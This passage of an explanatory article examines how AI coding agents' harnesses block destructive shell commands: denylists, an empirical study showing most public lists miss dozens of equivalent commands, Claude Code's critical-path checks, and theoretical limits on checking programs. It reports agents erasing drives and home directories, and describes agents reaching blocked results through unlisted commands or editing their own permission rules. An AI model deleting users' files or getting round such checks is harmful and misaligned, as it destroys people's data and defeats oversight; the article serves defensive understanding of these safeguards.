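A model that follows these documents can still delete the wrong folder. If it mistakes `$HOME` for the path to a temporary directory, deleting that directory will seem proportionate and harmless. The 2025 *Model Spec* offers better protection against this in its more procedural parts, which suggest that before an irreversible step, a model could back up the current state or do a dry run, which means going through the operation without making the changes. A dry run that listed the files to be deleted would show the user's own documents, even if the model was wrong about the variable.

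## Lists of forbidden commands and how much they miss

A model will still propose a command it has misjudged, so developers also put rules in the harness, where the model cannot override them. The simplest kind is a denylist, a list of commands the agent may not run. If Ana never wants an agent to send her shop's code to the shared server, she can add one line about `git push`, and the harness will refuse any command that matches it. How well this works depends on how the harness compares her line with the agent's command, and on how many other commands have the same effect.

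### Writing an entry

In Claude Code, an entry names a tool and gives a pattern in parentheses. `Bash(git push *)` covers commands in the Bash shell that begin with `git push`. The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any text, including spaces. Because of the space before the asterisk, `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` but not `lsof`, an unrelated program that lists open files. `Bash(ls*)` matches both. If an entry is only `Bash`, with no pattern, Claude Code doesn't show the tool to the model at all, according to Anthropic.

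Codex matches commands word by word. A rule with the pattern `["git", "push"]` applies when the first two words of the command are `git` and `push`, and a rule can list alternatives for any position. According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, accepts either a prefix or a regular expression, which is a more flexible notation for describing text. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also accepts regular expressions.

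The table shows how Ana could write an entry about `rm` in five agents. For Codex and Gemini CLI it gives only the main fields.

| Agent | Entry | Which rule wins | Result of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Bash(rm *)` in the deny list | Deny, then ask, then allow | Refuses |
| Codex | `pattern = ["rm"]`, `decision = "forbidden"` | The strictest | Refuses to run it outside the sandbox |
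| OpenCode | `"action": "shell"`, `"resource": "rm *"`, `"effect": "deny"` | The last one that matches | Refuses |
| VS Code | `"rm": false` | `false` over `true` | Asks the user |
| Gemini CLI | `commandPrefix = "rm"`, `decision = "deny"` | The one with the highest priority | Refuses |

Patterns can also match harmless commands. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* gives an example rule that requires approval for any command containing a certain word. If Ana wrote a similar rule for `rm -rf`, VS Code would also require approval when the agent searched her notes for that text.

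### When rules disagree

In Claude Code, deny rules always take precedence, so Ana cannot forbid `rm` in general and still let the agent clear its cache. She can do both in OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with models from many companies. OpenCode's *Permissions* explains that the last matching rule applies, so she can deny `rm *` and then allow `rm -rf cache` on the next line.

The drawback is that a careless line at the end can override every rule above it. If Ana later adds a rule that allows all shell commands, it cancels her earlier denials. OpenCode also places the rules for individual agents after the general ones, so an agent's own settings can reverse a general rule. For restrictions that must not be overridden, OpenCode has a separate kind of entry called a policy, which it checks after all the rules and saved approvals. A policy can change "allow" or "ask" to "deny" but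 can never grant permission.

Gemini CLI settles conflicts with a number. Each rule has a priority *p* from 0 to 999 and belongs to a tier with a base *t*, which is 1 for Google's built-in rules, 4 for the user's and 5 for an administrator's. The final priority is

*t* + *p*/1000.

A user's rule can therefore reach at most 4.999, which is below an administrator's weakest rule at 5.000. Within Ana's own tier, however, an allow rule with priority 200 overrides a deny rule with priority 100. By contrast, GitHub states that in Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, deny rules take precedence even when the user has started the agent with an option that allows all tools.

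These differences make it risky to copy a list from one agent to another. If a developer moved a list of forbidden commands into VS Code as `false` entries, VS Code would ask for approval to run those commands rather than block them, and sometimes it would not ask. Microsoft notes that in sessions that use the Copilot harness, VS Code can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the user's rules. In Gemini CLI, a rule could have no effect because of where its author saved it. Google warned in 2026 that policies stored in a project's own folder were "currently non-functional" and told users to put them in their user or administrator settings.

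### Commands joined together

A shell can run several commands from one line. An agent might write `git status && rm -rf cache`, which shows the state of the project and, if that succeeds, deletes the cache. A harness that checks only the start of the line would detect the harmless `git` command but miss the deletion.

Claude Code therefore splits the line and checks each part. One forbidden part blocks the whole line, even if it sits inside a loop, but an allow rule must cover every part that Claude Code does not already treat as harmless. VS Code and Gemini CLI also check the parts separately. Codex splits simple chains of plain words but treats a more complicated script as a single command and applies the rules to the whole. OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true for allow rules because permission for one part cannot carry over to the rest.

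Some harnesses also simplify a command's text before comparing it with their rules. Claude Code ignores a few common prefixes such as `timeout 30`, which stops a program after 30 seconds, so a rule about `npm test` also applies to `timeout 30 npm test`. In PowerShell, a Windows shell where many commands have short alternative names, Claude Code replaces the common ones with the full names first. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that a rule for `Get-ChildItem`, which lists files, also matches `dir`.

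This helps with the variations the harness's developers thought of. But the harness still compares words, and splitting a command correctly is hard. Microsoft warns that the grammars VS Code uses may not identify every part of a command.

### What the makers promise

Most makers of these agents tell users not to treat such rules as a security boundary, meaning a limit that holds even when someone tries to get past it. According to Anthropic, a deny rule for a shell command "covers the invocation Claude usually produces" but is not a security boundary around the program. The rule matches the text Claude writes, and the same program can often be started with different text. Anthropic recommends the sandbox when a restriction must hold.

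Microsoft calls its rules for terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". An earlier version of Google's documentation said that command blocking in Gemini CLI relied on simple string matching and was "not a security mechanism", though the same page called the checking logic "secure and flexible". It advised users to list the commands they wanted to permit instead. Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* now marks the blocking setting as deprecated and directs users to the policy engine. The newer rules are easier to organise, but those for shell commands still compare text.

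OpenCode's *Security*, in a copy that accompanies a fork (a separately maintained version) of the program, says the permission system is a way to keep users aware of what the agent is doing and was "not designed to provide security isolation". Zed is another code editor with an agent, and its *Sandboxing* describes permission rules as "of limited use" when an agent runs a complicated script, because the harness checks only the command that starts the script. The script that nearly emptied a developer's cloud storage is an example.

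Chen and Lin argue that denylists still provide most of the protection in practice. If a user reviews the unlisted commands and approves almost all of them, only the denylist reliably blocks anything. This argument is weaker where a classifier or a sandbox also limits the agent. But many developers write these lists, and they can't learn from the disclaimers how much a typical list leaves out.

### What it means for a list to be complete

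To measure this, Chen and Lin define completeness exactly, using their distinction between a rule, which depends only on a command and its arguments, and an operation, which is a change in the computer's state. A denylist is a set of rules, and it blocks a command if at least one rule does. The definition doesn't specify how a rule matches a command, so it covers both Codex's prefixes and Claude Code's wildcards.

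Let *P* be the set of all commands, with their arguments, that perform an operation on a given computer, and let *B* be the set of commands that the list blocks. The definitions then amount to the following:

- The list targets the operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it, so that *P* and *B* overlap.
- The list fully blocks the operation if it also blocks every other command that performs it, so that *P* ⊆ *B*.
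- If the list targets the operation but some command in *P* lies outside *B*, the list blocks the operation incompletely.

One of the lists they examined comes from an open-source project on GitHub. Its six rules concern files with names ending in `.env`, which often hold passwords. They forbid the agent from opening these files with `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` or `grep`, the programs most developers would think of. The list is clearly meant to stop the agent from printing the files' contents, but it blocks this operation incompletely because other standard programs can print them too.

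The same list has no rule against printing the project's `README`, a public introduction to the code. Chen and Lin don't count that as a gap, since the list doesn't block any way of printing the file and the developers presumably didn't want to forbid it.

*P* also depends on the computer. If Ana installs a new program that can delete files, a list that fully blocked deletion may no longer do so, even though nobody has edited it.

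### What the lists left out

Chen and Lin applied these definitions to 1,709 denylists from public GitHub projects, which contained 13,332 rules, or about eight per list. They randomly selected 1,000 Claude Code lists from the 24,453 projects that had one, and added 573 lists for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. Most of the projects were small, and only 80 had 100 or more stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow.

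The study covered seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. Moving a file counts as a copy followed by a deletion. The reference computer ran Debian 13.5, a version of Linux, with the programs normally found on a developer's laptop. Chen and Lin counted a command as missing from a list only after running it in an isolated environment and confirming that it had the effect in question.

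Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that targeted it were incomplete. The result was similar for all three agents. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest share of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations, but there were only 11 of these projects, too few to show that popular projects write better lists.

These percentages, which go as high as 98.6%, are the share of lists that are incomplete, not the share of dangerous commands that get through. A list that misses one command counts as incomplete, just like a list that misses fifty. The number of commands an author would have to add gives a better idea of the size of the gap.

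| Operation | Fewest missing commands | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Changing permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Changing ownership | 7 | 11 | 12 |

More lists targeted deletion than any other operation. To cover it fully, a list needed 54 more commands on average. That is close to the maximum of 58, so a typical list named only a few of the commands that could delete a file. To close all its gaps, a list needed 180 more commands on average, and in one case 603.

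The figures for permissions are much smaller because few programs change them. A list meant to forbid changing permissions on the reference computer would need about three more entries to be complete. The figures for reading are the largest because a great many programs open files and display some of their contents as part of their ordinary work. Forbidding all of these programs would leave the agent able to do very little.

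### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. The simplest is that the people who write the lists don't know some commands exist. To test this, Chen and Lin compared each command's chance of being missing from a list with its rank in Debian's Popularity Contest, a survey of the software that Debian users have installed. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing for six of the operations, but popularity made no clear difference for deletion.

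This is consistent with ignorance but doesn't prove it, since an author might know about an obscure program and leave it out because an agent is unlikely to use it. And if popular commands were missing from the rules about deletion about as often as rare ones, unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for those gaps.

Another explanation is that authors deliberately leave out versatile tools because they want the agent to use them for other things. Chen and Lin compared 35 commands that can perform more than one of the seven operations with 109 that can perform only one. The median versatile command was missing from 664 lists that targeted something it could do, against 281 for the median single-purpose command. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but the effect was small by the usual conventions. A randomly chosen versatile command would be missing from more lists than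 a randomly chosen single-purpose one about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

Chen and Lin regard this as confirmation, but the same result could arise without anyone making a deliberate choice. A command that can read, write and delete has three chances to be missing from a list, compared with one for a command that can only read. Only the people who wrote the lists could say whether they left a tool out on purpose, and the study did not interview them. The comparison also involves only 144 commands, although the study counts 217 as missing for reading alone, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

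Chen and Lin conclude that list authors mostly overlook documented functions, not hidden ones that they would not expect from a command's everyday use. They measured everyday use by the TLDR pages, short summaries of common commands that volunteers maintain. Of the commands whose page mentioned an operation, 40.1% were missing from lists that targeted it, compared with 5.7% of the rest.

The percentages show only that a command is more likely to be missing from the lists when its summary mentions the operation. This is expected, since many commands whose summaries don't mention the operation can't perform it. But if this second group is much larger, it could still contain most of the missing commands. For reading, 15.3% of the second group was missing from the lists, so functions that the summaries don't mention may explain more of the gaps for that operation.

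Versatile tools would remain a problem even if Ana knew every program that can delete a file. She could add them all to her list, but the agent needs some of them to build and test her shop. Chen and Lin did not measure how many harmless commands a complete list would block.

Even an agent's developers can leave a program off their list. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, such as the interpreters for Python and other programming languages. These programs are meant to go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a program present on every common Linux system, and they reported the gap to Anthropic.

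### How far the findings reach

The study covers only Linux. Many of the drives that agents have erased were on Windows machines, which have different commands and shells, so the Debian figures can't be used to work out how many entries a Windows list would miss. The study also leaves out network operations, such as deleting a cloud database, because testing them would have required simulated servers.

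For the seven operations that Chen and Lin covered, their figures are a lower bound on how much the lists miss. Every missing command they counted had the forbidden effect, but there may be others they did not find. No search could settle the question for every program, because no general method can work out in advance what a program will do.

The figures also depend on a guess about what each list's author wanted to prevent. Chen and Lin infer this from what the list blocks, so they assume a list with a rule against `rm` is meant to prevent deletion in general. Inferring a broad aim is reasonable for the six rules about `.env` files, where the list's author was plainly trying to be thorough. But someone who writes a single rule about `rm` may only want to stop the agent from using `rm` carelessly, and the list may be adequate for that.

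The study measured only the lists, not the harnesses around them, and a harness may still stop a command that its list misses. In Claude Code's manual mode, most deletions that match no rule still produce a prompt. The same gap is more serious in OpenCode, where the default policy allows nearly everything.

### What a short list can still do

Chen and Lin assume an attacker who has read the list and can choose the agent's commands. A list with one gap offers little protection against such an attacker. But an agent that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to avoid the list. It usually writes the command that most developers would write, which is the one most likely to be on the list.

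The best-documented losses fit this description. `rmdir /s /q d:\` erased the photographer's drive, and `rm -rf` erased the Mac user's home directory. Both are standard ways to delete a directory. A deny rule for `rm -rf` would have stopped the command on the Mac, but it would also have stopped the agent from removing the three project folders in the same command. Nobody has measured how often agents' destructive mistakes use standard commands like these, so the share that a short list would catch is unknown.

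Some makers build in a few rules of this kind. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code asked before removing the filesystem root or the home directory, even in the mode that skips all other prompts. Anthropic called this a "circuit breaker against model error". No setting can override Zed's built-in rules against commands such as `rm -rf /`. Hardly anyone wants to run these commands, so the rules rarely get in users' way.

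By the same reasoning, a command belongs on a user's own list if the agent is likely to propose it, it could do serious damage, and the user can easily do without the agent running it. `git push` is a good candidate, because if the harness blocks it, Ana can review the changes and run the command herself. Blocking every use of `rm` is less convenient, because she would have to do all of the agent's cleanup.

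Fixed rules are also easy to test before the agent runs any commands. In Codex, a rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex tests them when it loads the rule. OpenAI also provides a command that shows how the rules would apply to any line of text. Claude Code warns at startup if a deny rule names a tool that doesn't exist, which catches spelling mistakes. A classifier is much harder to test this way because its decisions can change with the conversation.

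When a rule blocks a command, the agent often looks for another way to finish the task, and it may use an unlisted command with the same effect without intending to evade the rule. Codex and Gemini CLI therefore let the author attach an explanation to a rule. Google's example reads "Deletion is permanent", and OpenAI advises authors to suggest an alternative. Ana's message could tell the agent to move unwanted files into a folder called `to-delete`, where she can check them before they are deleted. This makes a second attempt at deletion less likely, but if the agent does try an unlisted command, her other rules and the permission mode determine whether it runs.

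## Protecting system directories, home directories and drive roots

Many programs can delete files, but only a few locations on a computer would be catastrophic to lose: the filesystem root, the drives, the system directories and each user's home directory. A developer can therefore list the locations to protect instead of the commands to prohibit. Such a rule allows `rm -rf cache` but blocks `rm -rf /`. Programmers added a similar rule to `rm` itself about twenty years before AI agents began erasing drives.

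### Why `rm` refuses to delete the root

In the early 2000s, engineers working on Solaris, Sun Microsystems' version of Unix, wanted to make `rm` refuse the command `rm -rf /`. Beck (2004) recalls in *Slash is Safe* that changing the code was trivial and that the hard part was persuading the standards committee. POSIX, the standard for how Unix-like systems behave, let `rm` refuse only two names outright: `.`, the current directory, and `..`, the directory above it. Some committee members saw no reason to add `/`. Beck's side eventually argued that a recursive deletion of `/` would at some point try to delete `.` and `..`, which `rm` could already refuse, so it should be allowed to refuse at the start. The committee accepted this, and `rm` in Solaris 10 refuses with the message "rm of / is not allowed".

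The GNU project, which supplies `rm` on most Linux systems, already had an option called `--preserve-root` that made `rm` refuse to delete the root directory, but users had to turn it on. On 31 August 2006, Eggert (2006) pointed out in *coreutils 'rm /' incompatibility with 2006-06-30 draft POSIX* that a new draft of the POSIX standard required this refusal, and two days later Eggert made the option the default. GNU's *Treating / specially* illustrates the danger with `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, where a stray space makes the whole system a target as well as `tmp/junk`. Anyone who wants to delete everything has to add `--no-preserve-root`.

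The current standard, from The Open Group (2024), requires `rm` to print a message and skip any target that "resolves to the root directory". Many paths can resolve to the same directory, so GNU's `rm` identifies the target by its device and inode numbers, as the kernel does, and compares them with the root's. It therefore refuses every path that leads to the root, whereas a denylist entry for `rm -rf /` matches only that text.

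This protection is narrow. `chmod` and `chown`, which change permissions and ownership, still work on the whole tree by default because tradition and POSIX require it. GNU considers them arguably more dangerous than `rm` here, since they often run faster and damage more files before an alert user can interrupt them. `rm` also gives no special treatment to directories just below the root, such as `/home`, a gap that mattered in 2015.

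### The Steam bug

In January 2015, a user called keyvin reported a bug in the Linux version of Steam, Valve's program for buying and running games. Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024) recounts that keyvin had moved the Steam folder to another drive and left a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, in its old place. Steam failed to start, crashed and reinstalled itself, and by then it had deleted all of keyvin's files, including those on a 3 TB external drive that held the backups. Most of the important files were also stored in the cloud.

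bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) traces the loss to one line in Steam's start-up script:

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

The line was supposed to empty Steam's folder before a fresh start, using the path stored in the variable `STEAMROOT`. When the script could not find the folder, the variable was empty, and the command became `rm -rf "/"*`. According to GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015), the comment above the line read "Scary!", so whoever wrote it seems to have known it was risky.

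`--preserve-root` had been the default for more than eight years, but it did not prevent the deletion. The shell replaces an asterisk with the matching names before it starts the program, so `rm` received a list such as `/bin`, `/boot`, `/home` and `/media`. None of these is the root directory, so `rm` deleted whatever the user had permission to delete.

In a statement quoted by Kotaku, Valve said that only a handful of users had reported the problem, all after moving their Steam folder by hand. The company said it could not reproduce the fault but was adding extra checks. A GamingOnLinux reader posted the fix from Steam's test version, which ran the deletion only if the variable was not empty.

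### One command with a full and an empty variable

An agent could easily write the same kind of line while clearing Ana's cache. Suppose it stores the cache's path in a variable, `DIR`, and then proposes `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`. The `/*` matches all files and folders directly inside the directory except hidden ones.

| Command | Value of `DIR` | What the shell does | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | `/home/ana/shop/cache` | Gives `rm` the names of everything in `/home/ana/shop/cache/` | The cached files |
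| `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | Empty | Gives `rm` the names of everything in `/` | Every file that Ana has the right to delete |
| `rm -rf "${DIR:?}"/*` | `/home/ana/shop/cache` | Gives `rm` the names of everything in `/home/ana/shop/cache/` | The cached files |
| `rm -rf "${DIR:?}"/*` | Empty | Prints an error and never starts `rm` | Nothing |

The variable could be empty because the agent misspelled its name or because the command that was supposed to produce the path failed. Only the slash and asterisk would then remain, so the path would start at the root directory. Without them, the command would be `rm -rf "$DIR"`, which does nothing when the variable is empty because a blank name matches no file.

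The characters `:?` are a guard built into the shell. GNU's *3.5.3 Shell Parameter Expansion* explains that if the variable is unset or empty, the shell prints an error and does not run the command. A script then stops, while an interactive shell stays open. ShellCheck, a program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, covers this situation in rule *SC2115*, which uses Steam's line as the example of what not to write and adds the guard to correct it.

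The guard catches only a missing value. If `DIR` contains `/home/ana`, the shell runs the command and deletes everything in Ana's home directory except the hidden files. For the same reason, the guard would not have prevented GPT-5.6 from deleting `$HOME`, which normally has a value.

The guard works because the shell has the variable's value when it runs the command. A harness reads the line earlier, when the value of `DIR` may not be available. `rm` runs later and receives only the final list of names, with no sign that they came from an empty variable.

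### Which targets Claude Code treats as critical

Claude Code checks every `rm` and `rmdir` command for critical paths before running it. In November 2026, these paths included the filesystem root and its direct children, the home directory, Windows drive roots and their top-level directories, and the working directory and all its parents. If Ana starts a session in `/home/ana/shop`, or in `C:\work\shop` on Windows, the check sorts targets as follows.

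| Target | Critical? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `/` | Yes | It is the filesystem root |
| `/etc` or `/data` | Yes | It is a direct child of the root |
| `/home/ana` | Yes | It is the home directory and a parent of the working directory |
| `/home/ana/shop` | Yes | It is the working directory |
| `/home/ana/shop/cache` | No | It is inside the working directory |
| `/home/ana/photos` | No | It is inside the home directory |
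| `D:\` | Yes | It is a drive root |
| `D:\photos` | Yes | It is at the top level of a drive |
| `D:\photos\2025` | No | It is one level further down |

The list would have covered the commands that erased the photographer's `D:` drive and the Mac user's home directory. But it protects folders by location, regardless of what they contain. Ana's photographs get special protection if they are in a folder at the top of `D:`, but not if they are in a folder inside her home directory, where most people keep them. Claude Code applies its ordinary rules to targets that are not on the list, so in Manual mode it would normally still prompt Ana before deleting `/home/ana/photos`.

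### How the check works out a target

To compare a command with the list, Claude Code has to interpret the command roughly as the shell would. It resolves relative paths from the working directory. On Windows, it recognises other ways of writing `C:\` and the short names that the system keeps for older programs, such as `C:\Users\LONGNA~1`.

Claude Code treats a removal as critical when a slash or `/*` directly follows a variable in the path. It blocks `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` even if `DIR` contains the path of a harmless cache, because the command would start at the root if the variable were empty. Writing `"${DIR:?}"`, which makes the command fail if the variable is empty, avoids the block. For `$HOME`, Anthropic asks for the full path instead, because `$HOME` normally has a value and would pass that check. It also asks for the full path when a variable's value comes from a command that prints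 a directory, such as `DIR=$(pwd)`, which stores the path of whatever directory the shell is in.

The check also looks inside commands that contain other commands. In an example from Anthropic, a cleanup command searches for temporary items and runs a small script for each one. The script refers to the item as `$1` and deletes `"$1"/*`. If the script is in double quotes, the outer shell fills in `$1` too early, when it is normally blank, so each match produces a deletion that starts at the root. With single quotes, the inner shell fills in the right path. An experienced programmer could miss this difference in a permission prompt, but Claude Code flags the double-quoted version and lets the single-quoted one pass.

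When Claude Code cannot confirm that it has parsed a command the way the shell will, it handles the command as it would a critical removal and reports that it has not ruled out a dangerous `rm`. This can happen even when the command contains no `rm`.

### What each permission mode does

Allow rules don't apply to removals that Claude Code recognises as critical. If a user allows `rm *` to avoid approving every cleanup, Claude Code still won't treat that rule as permission to delete the user's home directory.

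What happens next depends on the permission mode. `acceptEdits` lets the agent edit and delete files in the working directory without asking, `dontAsk` blocks any action that would need a prompt, and `bypassPermissions` skips nearly all prompts. The September column below comes from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and the other column shows how Claude Code behaved two months later.

| Permission mode | September 2026 | November 2026 |
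|---|---|---|
| Manual and `acceptEdits` | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `auto` | Sends the command to the classifier | Asks in the terminal, with a two-minute limit; denies elsewhere |
| `dontAsk` | Denies the command | Denies the command |
| `bypassPermissions` | Asks the user | Asks in the terminal, with a two-minute limit |

Plan mode, in which the agent proposes changes before making them, changed similarly. In September it sent some critical removals to the classifier, but by November it no longer did so by default.

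The change in auto mode moves the decision from a second model, the classifier, to the user. The classifier doesn't tire of reviewing actions as a person does, but it can be wrong about what the user agreed to, and a mistake about a home directory is very damaging. Agents rarely have a good reason to delete a home directory, so users should get few extra questions.

If Claude Code asks the user to approve a critical removal and gets no answer within two minutes, it denies the command and tells the model what to do instead. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If three of these prompts expire in one session, Claude Code stops showing them and denies further critical removals immediately until the user sends a new message. An agent working overnight can therefore lose a few minutes to these prompts, but it can't get a critical removal approved by waiting.

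### How the list grew

The list was much shorter at the start of 2026. The March release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.84* mention better detection of removals aimed at Windows drive roots. In May, Anthropic's documentation named only the filesystem root and the home directory. It probably did not list everything the program detected, since the March release already covered drive roots.

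By September, Anthropic had documented the root's direct children, the drive roots with their top-level directories, and the working directory with its parents. It had also added the rule about a variable followed by `/*`, eleven years after Steam's script showed the need for it. Version 2.1.292 added short names and alternative spellings of `C:\`. The November documentation also covered mounted drives (disks that macOS and Linux show as folders, such as `/Volumes/USB`) and scripts written inside a command.

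Windows needed separate checks because its shells have their own deletion commands. PowerShell uses `Remove-Item`, and the older `cmd` has `rd`, `rmdir`, `del` and `erase`. Claude Code treats these more strictly than `rm`. It denies `Remove-Item` without asking, in every mode, if the target is a drive root, a top-level directory or the home directory. Since version 2.1.283, it has done the same by default for the `cmd` commands when the agent runs them from PowerShell. In these commands, it treats a PowerShell variable after literal text as empty, so `"C:\$name"` counts as `C:\`.

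The Windows rules are also less consistent. Claude Code denies any `Remove-Item` command whose target ends in `\*`, so the agent cannot run `Remove-Item dist\*` to empty the `dist` folder in Ana's project, which holds generated files. The rule does not cover `del /q dist\*`, which deletes the files in that folder.

Most of the year's additions cover new ways of writing a place that was already on the list, or new commands that can delete it, so they don't mean that the number of critical places on a computer grew. A list of targets starts out shorter than a list of commands, but a harness that reads text still has to recognise every target in every way it can be written. `rm` avoids this work by using the kernel to find which directory a path leads to.

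### False alarms and ways to turn the check off

As the check became broader, it could interrupt more ordinary work. Losing an external drive on a Mac is as serious as losing a D: drive on Windows, but some people keep their projects on external drives. If Ana works in `/Volumes/USB` and the agent runs `rm -rf build` to remove generated files, the target is `/Volumes/USB/build`. Claude Code asks her first, even if she has allowed `rm`, because the folder is directly under a mounted drive.

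Anthropic lets users turn this prompt off, but the setting applies to whole drives as well as to the folders on them. If Ana turns it off to stop the questions about `build`, she also loses the special prompt for another external drive. Her working directory remains a critical path, so the agent must still ask before deleting `/Volumes/USB` itself while she works there. A narrower setting, such as an exception for folders named `build`, would remove less protection.

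Separate settings turn off the checks on targets that come entirely from another command's output, on critical paths typed inside an inline script, and on deletions through `cmd`. Another setting removes the two-minute limit, which in auto mode returns the decision to the classifier, as in September.

Since version 2.1.311, users can also turn off the critical-path prompts in `bypassPermissions` mode. Anthropic recommends this only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can accept losing. There is a reasonable case for turning them off there, because in a disposable virtual machine even `rm -rf ~` may be an ordinary cleanup, and a prompt would only delay the work.

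Claude Code reads these settings from the environment in which the user starts it and ignores them in its settings files, so a careless line in a shared project can't remove the protection on every colleague's computer. But the settings also show that a check can quickly lose its value if it is wrong too often. Anthropic does not give figures for how often users approve the prompts, which would help show whether each part of the check is worth the interruptions.

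### Files that an agent should not change unasked

Writing to a file can do lasting damage, just as deleting a directory can. Claude Code has a separate list of protected paths that limits writing rather than deletion. Most of the files on it are small, and many contain commands or settings that other programs will later run or apply.

Shell start-up files such as `.bashrc` and `.zshrc` are the clearest case, because the shell runs the commands in them when it starts. Suppose an agent adds Steam's line to Ana's `.bashrc` to keep a temporary folder tidy. The edit deletes nothing, so a reviewer who looks only for deletions would approve it. The next time Ana opens a terminal, perhaps weeks after the session ended, the shell runs the line under her user ID with no harness to check it. AI-Pulse's *Claude Code v2.1.160* (2026) reports that a June release made Claude Code ask before changing shell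 start-up files and build configuration files, because such changes could cause code to run unintentionally.

Other entries on the list carry similar risks. Files for Husky and pre-commit, two tools that run checks on code, specify commands that run when a developer saves changes to a project's history. `.npmrc` holds settings for npm, which downloads and installs code. The `.git` directory contains the project's history, which may be Ana's only way to recover an earlier version of her work.

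Anthropic also protects the agent's own settings, including most of the `.claude` directory. They contain the permission rules, so an agent that can edit them freely can change what it is allowed to do. Even without bad intentions, an agent might mistake a deny rule that keeps blocking its task for a configuration error and remove it. Allow rules in settings files therefore cannot approve writes to protected paths in advance. Anthropic exempts some files that the agent needs for its work, such as its plans and the notes it keeps between sessions.

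In Manual and `acceptEdits` modes, Claude Code prompts the user before writing to a protected path. Auto mode sends most of these writes to the classifier, and `dontAsk` mode blocks them. `bypassPermissions` mode allows them without a prompt, although critical removals still require one by default. Anthropic dropped the prompts for protected files in that mode in the spring of 2026 but kept the ones for catastrophic removals. The choice makes sense if the mode runs only in a disposable container, where a damaged `.bashrc` is discarded with everything else, but on an ordinary computer it leaves the start-up files exposed to the agent's mistakes.

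### What the checks do not cover

Anthropic warns that the critical-path check "can miss some commands" and does not replace a sandbox. If the check misses a removal command, a broad allow rule or `bypassPermissions` mode can approve it without a prompt.

The main check also covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, and separate checks cover the Windows commands. However accurately it parses the targets of `rm` and `rmdir`, it misses the same commands as a denylist that names only those two, and it can't detect deletions inside a script that the agent starts.

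Fewer details are available for other agents. Zed's built-in rules cover `rm -rf /` and similar commands. The target check that OpenAI reportedly added to Codex could protect folders that aren't on any fixed list, depending on what it compares the target with. GNU's `rm` also blocks the deletion of `/` for any agent that runs it, regardless of the harness.

A sandbox's limits on deletion apply to any program that runs inside it. But an agent needs to change the files it is working on, so Claude Code's sandbox still lets commands delete the working directory. Ana's working directory contains the whole shop, and the critical-path check can protect it from a mistaken `rm` that the sandbox would allow.

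## Why the list of dangerous operations cannot be completed

Anthropic extended its critical-path check several times in 2026, and the public denylists that Chen and Lin measured still lacked dozens of commands on average. More work would close many of these gaps, but there are several reasons to think it could not close all of them on a general-purpose computer. One is a mathematical theorem, and the others concern what a list's author cannot know in advance. Each reason has a reply that indicates what developers can still achieve.

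### No program can check every other program

Anyone who can look inside `cache` can easily predict the effect of `rm -rf cache`, but agents also constantly write and run programs, whose effects are harder to predict. Ana might want a checker that reads each program before it runs and determines whether the program will delete `orders.db`, the file that holds her shop's orders.

No such checker can be right about every program. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. No algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time for every program, whether the program has such a property. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies the theorem to whether a program's effects comply with a policy, which includes Ana's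 question.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose Ana had a perfect checker. Take any program *q* and build a new program *t* that does two things:

1. It runs *q* in a simulation, so that nothing *q* does reaches the disk.
2. If *q* ever finishes, it deletes `orders.db`.

The new program deletes the file if and only if *q* finishes, so the checker's result for *t* would also determine whether *q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

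*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Test runs of up to a million steps found nothing wrong, but a checker would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program as safe.

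The question becomes decidable if every program has a time limit. Ana could limit each program to an hour, and a checker could run it for that hour in an isolated copy of her system. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for essentially the whole time limit on some programs, so for those it saves almost no time over running them.

The theorem applies only to prediction. *The Two Boundaries* extends its conclusion to monitors that watch a program as it runs, but the extension holds only if the monitor has to predict the next action. When the kernel receives an `unlink` request for `orders.db`, it can refuse without having predicted the request.

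A checker can also refuse every program that it cannot prove safe. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) points out that no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and decidable at once. A sound checker never passes a harmful program, a complete one passes every harmless program, and a decidable one always reaches an answer. If Ana gives up completeness, her checker can be sound and always reach an answer, but it will block some harmless programs.

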